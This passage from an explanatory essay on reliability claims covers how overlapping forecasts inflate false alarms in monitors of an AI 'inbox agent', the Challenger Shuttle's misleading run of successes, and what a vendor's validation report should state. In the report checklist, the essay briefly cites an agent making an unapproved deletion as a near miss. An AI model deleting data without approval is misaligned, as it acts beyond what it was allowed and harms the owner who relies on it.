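Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, then replayed saved scores through the textbook version, which raised an alarm in all 180 runs. In a simulation, they traced one cause to overlap between forecasts. Each forecast covered the next 96 steps, so two successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. When only this overlap changed, alarms rose from 2 or 3 in 60 runs to 58 or 59. A monitor that scored the inbox agent every day on its failures over the next 100 days would have the same kind of overlap.

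False alarms can themselves cause damage. In Han and Qu's system, an alarm triggered a reset meant to help the program adapt. During a brief disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms made one forecasting model's peak error 12 times as large. With the other two models, the error grew out of control in all six runs.

The monitor can also miss a real change. Han and colleagues found that the program adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, which removed most of the evidence from the scores the monitor tracked. The change was clearer in the errors of the original, uncorrected model.

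The vendor could accurately say, "If the agent's scores are exchangeable, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%." The vendor should also report how often the monitor raised an alarm on ordinary data from the same deployment.

### Twenty-four successful Shuttle flights

A long run of successes can look like a margin of safety even when it contains warnings. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) notes that 24 Space Shuttle flights had succeeded before the loss of Challenger and its crew on 28 January 1986.

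In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from NASA's management. He pointed out that at the lower risk, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure risk of 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and its management 1 in 100,000.

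The 24 successes could not settle the disagreement. A run that long has a 79% chance of occurring if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 and an almost 100% chance if it is 1 in 100,000, so it favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only 1.3. The 95% upper limit on the risk per flight, based on those flights alone, was about 1 in 9. Earlier solid-fuel rockets provided more evidence, as 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of about 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials argued that these figures did not apply because the rockets had carried no crew.

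Hot gas leaked past an O-ring, a rubber seal, in one of Challenger's booster rockets. Seals had eroded on earlier flights, once to a third of their radius. Because a seal in a test had failed only when cut to a full radius, officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. If a new bridge's normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even though the bridge still stands. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as bad on the next one. He compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one pull of the trigger has little reason to feel safe about another.

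The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that one seal never sealed on a 1985 flight and its backup eroded. The manager of the booster project then imposed a formal constraint on launches, but he waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's.

NASA also narrowed its definition of failure. The FAA counted a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

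Later analysis suggests that the early Shuttle flights were lucky. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a risk model with 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at earlier dates. The risk had not fallen appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) puts the estimate for the first flight at 1 in 12. If that risk had stayed constant, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been about 12%.

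Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have shown. The difference came from dangers that people did not know about or underestimated. They found a similar gap for nuclear reactors, where the first full risk study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years and three occurred in about 15,000. Such comparisons are a better basis for safety margins than a count of successes, though three accidents give only a rough ratio.

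An honest summary of the Shuttle's record in January 1986 would have been: "All 24 flights returned safely. Seals eroded on several of them, and we do not understand what limits the erosion."

### What a validation report should state

A reader can check a vendor's claim if the report gives five things:

- **The event.** This is the exact definition of failure, fixed before the test, with near misses counted separately. For the inbox agent, a near miss might be an unapproved deletion that the owner stopped in time.
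- **The horizon.** The vendor should give the number of episodes over which the claim applies and the failure rate measured over that length.
- **The number of independent deployments.** The report should show how many deployments had at least one failure and which of them share software, data or owners.
- **Censoring.** Readers need to know how many deployments stopped early, when and why, especially if owners cancelled because the agent had worried them.
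- **The assumption that carries the claim past the window.** If the claim covers a longer period than the test, the vendor should name the assumption, give the evidence for it and say what observation would refute it. A vendor with no such assumption should end the claim where the test ended.
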